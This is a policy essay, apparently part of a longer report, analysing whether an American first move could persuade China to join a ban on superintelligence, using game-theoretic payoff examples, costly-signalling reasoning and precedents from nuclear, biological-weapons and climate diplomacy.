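Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more confident that this is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two beliefs that make people want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that the same beliefs make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to fall under another country's power might attack first. Any AI that could defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. Whoever commanded it would also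 have overwhelming power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think would probably end liberal democracy in the United States.

In their example, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text and is presumably a slip.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees even a one in nine chance that the other will, so verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

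However, this applies only to governments that see superintelligence this way, and Chinese leaders probably don't yet. For them, mutual restraint may be worth much less than 10.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the chance of losing control of AI must be for a simple race between two countries to be an assurance game. If losing control would be k times as bad as winning would be good, the chance must be above 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 10% for leaders who think losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 50% for leaders who think it would be exactly as bad as winning would be good.

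This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped racing. Fear of losing does raise the amount of trust a country needs, as the −6 did above, but it can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten everybody, such as misuse and loss of control.

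An American first move would therefore work best on Chinese leaders who already fear losing control of AI. It might also persuade some others to share that fear. If the United States gave up a valuable advantage while in the lead, Beijing would have some reason to think that American warnings were sincere and perhaps correct.

### When would China believe it?

Beijing can't see whether an American government means to keep its word, so it has to judge from what that government does. Some acts, known as costly signals, are much stronger evidence of sincerity than others because an insincere government would be unlikely to take them.

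Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 40% chance that the American government is sincere, meaning it would keep to a ban. It then makes a gesture that 90% of sincere governments and 60% of insincere ones would make. Out of 100 such governments, 36 of the 40 sincere ones and 36 of the 60 insincere ones would make the gesture. Chinese leaders who see it should therefore raise their estimate only to 50%, which is still too low to make restraint the better choice in the worked example.

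If only 10% of insincere governments would make the gesture, 36 sincere governments and 6 insincere ones would make it. The estimate rises to 36 out of 42, or about 86%, and restraint becomes the better choice. These numbers are also illustrative. To raise the estimate from 40% to two thirds, Washington needs a gesture that sincere governments are at least three times as likely to make as insincere ones.

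Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out that two trustworthy countries can reassure each other in this way if trustworthy countries are willing to take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported his model's predictions about the direction in which signals shift people's choices. But people in a laboratory have much less to lose than a government does.

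*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how a United States that expects to get very powerful AI first could convince its rivals that it won't use the AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. First, the AI might make the United States so strong that the penalties that deter it today would no longer matter. Second, governments change, so even a sincere promise may no longer hold a few years later.

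A ban would ease the first difficulty, because neither country would gain that kind of power while the ban held, but it wouldn't ease the second. In the example, a 25% chance that a later president would start racing again cuts Beijing's 86% to about 64%, just below what it needs. Beijing wouldn't find that chance far-fetched, given how quickly Washington has reversed its own chip rules.

Expense alone does not make a gesture convincing. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive government would also pay a large sum to look peaceful, because it would have even more to gain if its rivals held back until it was ready. They think penalties that fall only on a government that breaks its word are more promising. For instance, Washington could hand over assets that it would recover only if it kept its commitment, though they acknowledge that such a scheme has little precedent. Voters can also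 punish a leader for breaking a public promise, but American voters might not do so if the promise was to China.

### What could Washington do first?

The table rates five possible first moves. The ratings are rough, and each would depend on the details.

| Move | Cost to the United States | What China could see | How easily Washington could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping race language | Very low | Everything | Overnight |
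| Domestic licensing of frontier training | Moderate | The law and any public refusals | Slowly if Congress passed it, quickly if the president ordered it |
| Conditional moratorium | High, and higher each month | The announcement, but not every training run | At once if China didn't respond |
| Opening data centres to inspection | Moderate, mostly in lost secrets | A lot at declared sites, nothing at hidden ones | Quickly, but China would notice and would keep what it had learned |
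| Easing chip controls | Part of the American lead in compute | Nearly everything | Only for chips not yet delivered |

If an American president stopped talking about winning the AI race, China would have little evidence that American intentions had changed, because a president who still meant to win could do the same. China's ministries have also reacted much more strongly to chip rules than to slogans. Better language would probably help mainly at home, by making it easier for a president to explain a ban to Americans. Patell and Guest do think diplomacy has some value as evidence if officials say the same thing for years, and that it gives governments a place to negotiate more substantial steps.

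Under domestic licensing, American companies would need the government's permission to train frontier models. Washington would then have an answer if Beijing asked why it should restrain its companies when the US doesn't restrain its own. Licensing would also make Americans safer, so it would be largely worthwhile even if China did nothing. But a government trying to win the race might also want licensing, to keep its best models secure. Refusing a licence for a valuable model would therefore give Beijing much stronger evidence of American restraint than Congress passing the law would.

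Under a conditional moratorium, the United States would stop training more capable models for a fixed time and extend the halt only if China joined. This is the closest of the five moves to a ban. It is also the one an American government determined to win would be least likely to make, at least if China could verify that training had stopped.

The condition makes the move much less risky for Washington. Suppose that the United States values the outcomes as China does in the first table, and that both countries will race if nobody moves first. An irreversible halt gives the United States 4 if China follows and 0 if it doesn't, compared with 2 from a mutual race, so halting is worthwhile only if China is at least 50% likely to follow. If Washington could start again after losing some time, and this outcome were worth 1.5 instead of 0, a 20% chance would be enough. But if Washington can easily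 start again, Beijing has more reason to doubt that the halt will last. The United States also couldn't halt for long unless China responded, because Chinese companies are only months behind.

Chinese inspectors in American data centres would make a moratorium far more believable, but they would also learn things unrelated to compliance. Katzke and Futerman discuss research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten the inspected country's security. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* likewise warns that costly signals in AI involve trade-offs between transparency, privacy and security.

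Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this problem because they expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres and so stand out from civilian AI. Their argument is weaker for a ban as strict as MIRI's, which covers clusters as small as seventeen H100s, because inspectors would see a great deal of ordinary commercial work. One-sided inspection would also be very hard to defend in Congress, where members would ask what Americans were getting in return.

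Easing chip controls would respond to Beijing's main complaint, but it would be an ambiguous signal. An American government that wanted to dominate AI would be unlikely to sell China its best chips without getting something else in return. But Washington has already allowed sales of good chips in exchange for rare-earth magnets and a share of the revenue, so Beijing could see further easing as another business deal. More chips would also improve China's prospects in a race. In the worked example, that could raise the value to China of racing alone from 3 towards 5, turning an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Easing the controls would probably work better as part of an agreement, once inspectors could see how China was using the chips.

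Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States could show goodwill while giving up less, by publishing what it learns about keeping AI under control. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so sharing would make sense even in a race. For the same reason, Beijing would learn little from it about whether the United States was willing to stop.

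### Could the two countries move together?

If both governments stopped at the same time and could check on each other, neither would risk being the only one to stop. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposed something like this in 2025. Under the proposal, Trump and Xi would sign a treaty whose limits took effect only when models came close to posing a global threat, as judged by a network of AI safety institutes that included China. The two countries would govern compute on equal terms, in place of American chip controls. Replacing the controls would remove the appearance of containment more directly than an American halt that left them in force.

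Katzke and Futerman describe a related solution, in which one country credibly promises to cooperate if the other does. Some American industry leaders have said they would want such an arrangement. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. The next month Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, but by November he was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable.

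A simultaneous deal is safer than a first move and probably better for both sides, but it is harder to start. The governments would have to agree on definitions, inspectors and penalties while their companies kept racing, and each might suspect the other of negotiating to gain time. A small American first move could help, such as opening one large data centre to a joint trial of inspection methods or pausing one kind of research for three months during the talks. Small steps would also limit either country's losses if the other cheated.

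The theory does not show that China would join a ban only after an American first move. In an assurance game, China needs to believe that the Americans will stop, and a verified deal can convince it as well as a first move can. A first move would be necessary if Beijing distrusted Washington too much to negotiate, but Beijing has continued talks on AI while American chip controls were in force.

### The case for keeping the lead

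Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to race first and negotiate later, thinks a treaty would break down. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument. He wrote in 2024 that by the time both governments take AGI seriously enough to worry about safety, they will also realise that military and economic supremacy is at stake. If they are close in the race, each will be tempted to break the agreement and sprint to superintelligence, and each will fear that the other is about to. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". On this view, an American first move would do harm, because pausing would narrow the American lead when it mattered most.

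The worked example shows why a lead might also give Washington bargaining power. Suppose China is so far behind that a mutual race is worth only 0.5 to it instead of 2. Restraint is then the better choice for China if it sees just a one in three chance that the Americans will stop, because it has less to lose if they don't.

But an American government with a lead would have less reason to stop if it expected to win, and Chinese leaders would know this. If they lowered their estimate of the chance of American restraint from 50% to 20%, they would still race. Negotiating from strength works only if the stronger side can show that it will settle for less than victory, so the United States would still need to send a costly signal.

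Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can race for a decisive advantage without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can still win. A comfortable American lead would rule out the last of these, so the lead that gave Washington the most bargaining power would also give Beijing the strongest reason to attack. Brakel (2024) makes the same objection to Aschenbrenner in *Panda vs. Eagle*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. He thinks China and Russia would probably strike first to avoid subjugation. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because they think a government would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over something that looked harmless.

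People who oppose restraint can also appeal to a calculation that Katzke and Futerman themselves set out. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, building it themselves looks safer. But an agreement that cut the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5% would make waiting safer, so the argument depends on how well verification would work.

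China could use a short American pause to catch up, but getting far ahead would be harder, because it has much less compute and the United States could start again once it saw that China hadn't responded. The danger is greater if China can secretly do the work the United States has paused, or if American companies lose researchers and investors who don't return when the pause ends. A pause of a few months with a clear end date is therefore much less risky than Aschenbrenner's argument implies, but an open-ended one could be as bad as he fears.

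Some Americans object on principle to making any concession to a rival. Patell and Guest reply that reassuring China would serve American interests, because war with a country of similar strength would do terrible harm to the United States even if Americans won.

### How likely is an American first move?

The boldest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Trump received Xi at the White House the next day. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. Neither the ban nor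 the pause depends on what China does.

If the bill became law, Beijing could hardly dismiss it as a gesture, because an American government that secretly meant to win the race would be very unlikely to threaten to dissolve its own AI companies. But the bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence elsewhere through international agreements and "policies such as export controls". Chinese officials would probably welcome the restraint on American companies and condemn the export controls as containment.

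The same combination appears in the data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that the bill would ban exports of AI chips to any country without similar protections, including China. In principle, China could get the chips by passing similar laws, but the protections concern electricity bills, jobs and the environment as well as AI itself, which makes them an odd basis for an agreement on superintelligence.

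The ban bill also defines superintelligence more broadly than usual, including systems that merely match human performance across a wide range of tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would forbid. If so, the United States would give up more than MIRI's draft treaty would require, since the draft lets companies keep running most of their existing models. That would make the signal even more convincing and the bill even less likely to pass.

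Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the bill would get. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, and *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the news site Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But Trump would have to sign any bill, or two thirds of each house would have to override his veto. He has rejected a slowdown and promised that the United States will keep racing. A unilateral moratorium is therefore very unlikely before he leaves office in January 2029, unless an AI disaster changes his mind.

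Two other moves have somewhat better prospects. Congress could plausibly pass a law in 2027 requiring tests of frontier models and letting an agency block unsafe ones, especially now that Amodei and other industry leaders want rules. Trump might ease some chip controls again as part of a trade deal, though Congress is moving to tighten them. No serious American proposal would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres before China makes a similar commitment.

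The AI companies might also restrain themselves before the government acts. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, had proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which laboratories could raise only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

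Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within a week in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to work together, but warned that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Beijing would have the same worry, and it would also need access to American models to check the figures. The limits in the original proposal are meant to rise, so companies could follow it all the way to superintelligence if their safeguards kept up. But it does require a company to stop at a certain point until it can show that going further is safe, and two governments could write a similar rule into an agreement.

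The most realistic first move may be a narrower law banning recursive self-improvement, which Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize, according to Reason. The United States would give up much less under such a ban than by halting all advanced development, so Trump might be somewhat less hostile to it. China's safety framework already lists recursive self-improvement as a danger, and Beijing could respond with a similar rule without giving up the ordinary AI that its growth plans depend on. Washington would still have to show that American companies were obeying the ban, which would be harder than proving that they had stayed within a compute limit.

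## How has China responded to first moves in earlier arms control?

For more than forty years, China has told the two strongest nuclear powers to disarm first. In 1982 it said it would join in if the United States and the Soviet Union halved their arsenals. The United States and Russia have each since cut theirs by much more than half, but China has not joined. This is evidence against expecting China to follow an American halt to AI development. But China did stop testing nuclear weapons in 1996, even though stopping left it with far less testing experience than the United States. In 2014, China and the United States also announced climate targets together.

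### The 1982 offer

Huang Hua, China's foreign minister, made the offer at a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament. According to the United Nations (1982) record of the meeting, he wanted governments to act in this order:

1. All nuclear states agree not to use nuclear weapons. Until then, each promises not to use them first, and never to use them against countries that have none.
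2. The United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons, and cut every type by 50%.
3. The other nuclear states, including China, then stop too and reduce their arsenals on an agreed scale.

Huang argued that the superpowers had to go first because they had the largest arsenals and only they could wage a nuclear war. He distrusted proposals for a simple freeze because whoever is ahead in an arms race will "seek to freeze the status quo and maintain its superiority". Xin Qiang of Fudan University made almost the same objection in 2026, warning against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages.

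China risked very little by making the offer, since hardly anyone in 1982 expected the superpowers to halve their arsenals. A CIA assessment written before the session, *China at the UN*, described Beijing as highly sceptical of disarmament talks and predicted that it would use its independent position to win favour in the Third World.

When the superpowers began making deep cuts, China's condition became vaguer. A white paper by China's State Council Information Office (1995) described the 1982 proposal as a call for "drastically reducing" the two arsenals and left out the 50% figure. By then the United States had roughly halved its stockpile and Russia was on its way to doing the same. Leaving out the figure allowed Beijing to decide for itself when the cuts were deep enough.

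China can fairly reply that the superpowers never met its full condition, because Huang also asked them to stop improving their weapons and they didn't. Their halved arsenals were still many times larger than China's. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, argues in *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian* that disarmament is "not a mere game of numbers" and that governments should also rely less on nuclear weapons in their security policies.

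But China has also been building more nuclear warheads. The Pentagon estimated its stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 in 2024. China would not have needed to triple its arsenal if it were only waiting for its rivals to come down to its level, though its planners may have worried that American missile defences could stop a strike from a small arsenal.

An American president who plans to halt AI development in the hope that China will follow should therefore first ask Beijing to say exactly what it would do in return, and by when.

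### China's own first moves

China has sometimes moved first itself. On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. In the People's Republic's first speech to the UN General Assembly, in 1971, Qiao Guanhua told the superpowers that making the same promise would be "a strict test of their genuine desire for disarmament". *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a book from the Carnegie Endowment, quotes the speech and recounts what followed. China sent the other four nuclear powers a draft no-first-use treaty in January 1994, and that September Russia agreed to a mutual pledge. In 1998 China pressed President Clinton for the same pledge, but he agreed only that the two countries would stop aiming nuclear weapons at each other.

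China's no-first-use pledge was a weak signal by the standards of the signalling model. A country with few warheads has little to gain from striking first, and nobody can check the promise until a war starts. The United States had some reason not to make the same pledge, because it also relied on its nuclear weapons to deter attacks on its allies.

In 1985 China announced that it would cut its armed forces by a million people, and by 1990 they had fallen from 4.24 million to 3.2 million. The 1995 white paper presents this as unilateral disarmament while the two Cold War blocs were still in an arms race. It also explains that China wanted to concentrate on economic growth and improve the quality of its forces. China will evidently restrain itself without waiting for others when doing so benefits it at home. Halting AI development would instead hurt China at home, since Chinese leaders count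 on AI for growth.

### Three-way nuclear talks in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Trump said he thought China would be willing to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. Two days later, China's foreign ministry called the idea "neither reasonable nor realistic" (Blackburn, 2025).

Washington then made it easier for Beijing to refuse by asking China to accept limits just as those on American weapons ran out. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, a senior American official, said a new agreement would have to address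 "the breakout growth" of China's stockpile, according to the association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

Trump gave Xi a "denuclearization" proposal in Beijing in May and said the response was very positive. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, notes that the Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit didn't mention nuclear arms control.

By October Chinese officials were sending mixed messages about arms control. On the 15th the embassy in Washington said that talks were possible if the United States created the right conditions, in particular by respecting Beijing's key interests (the Russian news agency Sputnik, 2026). The next day foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's forces were not comparable to America's and Russia's, so asking it to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible (also reported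 by Sputnik).

The embassy's condition is political, so a cut in warheads might not satisfy it. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over a dispute about Taiwan. It could well demand concessions on Taiwan before accepting limits on AI, in which case lifting the chip controls wouldn't be enough.

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks didn't repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. This omission is weak evidence that China's policy has changed, especially since Mao had called the talks impossible five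 weeks earlier.

Trump also told Fox News that China had offered to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States got rid of 2,000. The American military stockpile is about 3,700 warheads, so China would be asking for a cut of slightly more than half, much as Huang did in 1982. Only Trump has described this offer. If he is right, Beijing has said what it would want in return for nuclear restraint, which it has never publicly done for AI.

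### The nuclear test ban

A ban on nuclear tests is more like a ban on superintelligence than arms cuts are, because it stops countries from developing a technology further but lets them keep what they have. China's response to the test ban is the best evidence that it might accept a freeze while it is behind.

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992, after which Congress imposed a moratorium. By then the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, over half the world's total. China tested seven more times, probably to finish new warhead designs, before announcing its own halt in July 1996, after 45 tests in all. That September it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature.

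China therefore accepted a permanent American advantage in test experience. But it already had working warheads, and a few hundred can deter a country with thousands. It also took nearly four years to stop testing. If the United States halted frontier AI training and China took that long to follow, Chinese companies, which are only months behind, would have plenty of time to overtake American ones.

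China also got some of what it wanted in the negotiations. It had argued for making inspections hard to start, and the treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of an executive council to approve an on-site inspection. Chinese negotiators would probably seek similar protection in an AI agreement, though the veto in MIRI's draft already gives China more protection than that.

The United States and China have both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but neither has ratified it, and it takes effect only once 44 named countries have done so. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. China's government had sent it to the legislature by 2000, but the legislature has never voted on it.

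The American refusal to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty probably contributed to China's, since Beijing has little reason to bind itself while Washington stays free. But China had three years to ratify before the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and other countries' choices show that it could have acted differently. Britain and France ratified in 1998, and Russia did so in 2000, after the Senate vote. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position.

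The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified the nuclear test ban treaty. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it before it can take effect still have not. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) names China, the United States and Russia among the nuclear powers that refuse.

This became a practical problem in 2026, when the United States accused China of secretly setting off a nuclear explosion in June 2020. The alleged explosion was equivalent to ten tons of TNT, which is tiny for a nuclear weapon. Mao called the accusation "entirely groundless" at the foreign ministry's press conference on 25 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the seismic data are inconclusive, and nobody can call a short-notice inspection because the treaty isn't in force. Trump has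 threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

The two governments have quietly discussed the accusation. CNN reported in October that China had proposed that the two countries visit each other's weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this to *Arms Control Today*, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

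If both countries signed a ban on superintelligence but never ratified it, they might end up in the same position. Each would say it was complying, and neither could send inspectors when it suspected the other of cheating.

### The 2014 climate announcement

Climate negotiators also argued about who should go first. China held that rich countries should cut their emissions before poor ones, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required cuts only from rich countries. The US Senate voted 95–0 that year against any agreement that exempted developing countries such as China.

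On 12 November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi avoided the problem by announcing their targets together in Beijing. The United States would reduce its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and by then about 20% of its energy would come from sources other than fossil fuels. Their officials had negotiated in private for months, so each president knew what the other would promise before committing himself. Obama had proposed limits on carbon from American power plants that June, which made his promise more believable.

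The United States and China moved at the same time but on very different terms: China could let its emissions rise for another decade and a half. Beijing dropped its demand that the United States go first but kept the principle that the United States should do more. An AI agreement could copy this by letting Chinese companies train models as capable as the best American ones before both countries stopped. That would answer Xin's objection, but supporters of a ban would probably dislike it because more companies would have very powerful models.

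The joint announcement helped produce the Paris Agreement the following year. Trump has since withdrawn the United States from it twice, and China stayed in both times. China can evidently keep a commitment after the United States abandons its own, at least when the commitment also brings cleaner air and helps China's solar and electric car industries. But the agreement didn't require China to admit foreign inspectors, and a country that cuts emissions alone doesn't risk falling under a rival's power.

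### First moves between other powers

**The Baruch Plan, 1946.** The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would destroy their bombs only after the control system was running. The Soviet Union replied that the Americans should destroy their bombs first and discuss inspection afterwards. Neither government gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin might have refused whichever step came first, since his scientists were already working on a bomb and the plan would have stopped them while the Americans kept their knowledge of how to build one.

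In 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without asking for anything in return. He gave up little, because his advisers doubted the weapons' military value and the United States had nuclear ones. The move helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and China joined in 1984. The convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Russia's president admitted this only in 1992. Nixon's move was sincere, but some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

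Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Seismometers could detect all but the smallest explosions, and in 1986 he let American scientists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration replied that it needed to test to keep its weapons reliable, and that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests. The United States tested more than twenty times before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

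**Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991.** In September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from its army and ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and the two countries pulled back thousands of weapons without a treaty. Bush could spare the weapons because the Soviet bloc they were meant to stop had collapsed. Both leaders also feared that some might be stolen. They didn't arrange any inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not fully carrying out the steps it had promised.

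### Where the comparison with AI fails

| Case | Who moved first | Cost to that country | Could others check? | Did others follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cuts since the 1980s | United States and Soviet Union | Moderate | Mostly, until New START expired | China didn't |
| Halt to nuclear tests, 1990–92 | Soviet Union, then United States | Low for the United States | Yes, except for very small tests | China did, in 1996 |
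| Climate targets, 2014 | Neither | Moderate | Largely | Both announced together |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Neither | Would have been very high | Only with inspectors | No |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | United States | Low | In part | Soviet Union signed, then cheated |
| Test moratorium, 1985 | Soviet Union | Moderate | Yes | United States didn't |
| Short-range weapons, 1991 | United States | Low | Hardly | Soviet Union did, perhaps not fully |

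Gorbachev's moratorium was a greater and more visible sacrifice than Bush's withdrawal, but it worked less well, probably because Reagan wanted to keep testing, while Gorbachev in 1991 wanted to get rid of the same weapons as Bush. This suggests that a visible sacrifice is not enough on its own. Seven cases can't prove a rule, but this is what one would expect in an assurance game.

The leaders who moved first in these cases mostly gave up things they could spare. American generals had little use for germ weapons in 1969 or nuclear artillery shells in 1991, and after 1,000 nuclear tests the United States could do without more. A ban on superintelligence would stop a technology that American companies are still building and that many officials expect to decide the contest with China. An American halt would therefore be a much stronger signal than any of these moves, and much harder for a president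 to order. The Baruch Plan, which failed, is the closest match in what the United States stood to lose.

Being behind the United States might also be more dangerous for China with superintelligence than with nuclear weapons. For decades, China could accept fewer tests and warheads because a small arsenal still protected it, but it might have no such protection against an American superintelligence.

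It isn't clear how Beijing would apply its rule that the strongest powers go first. It could point to the enormous American lead in compute and ask the United States to cut back until the two countries are closer. But its commerce ministry says that some Chinese models already lead the world, which makes it harder to argue that China is weak enough to be exempt. If Beijing insisted on the rule, it would probably ask American companies to stop first while Chinese companies caught up, and most of Washington would refuse.
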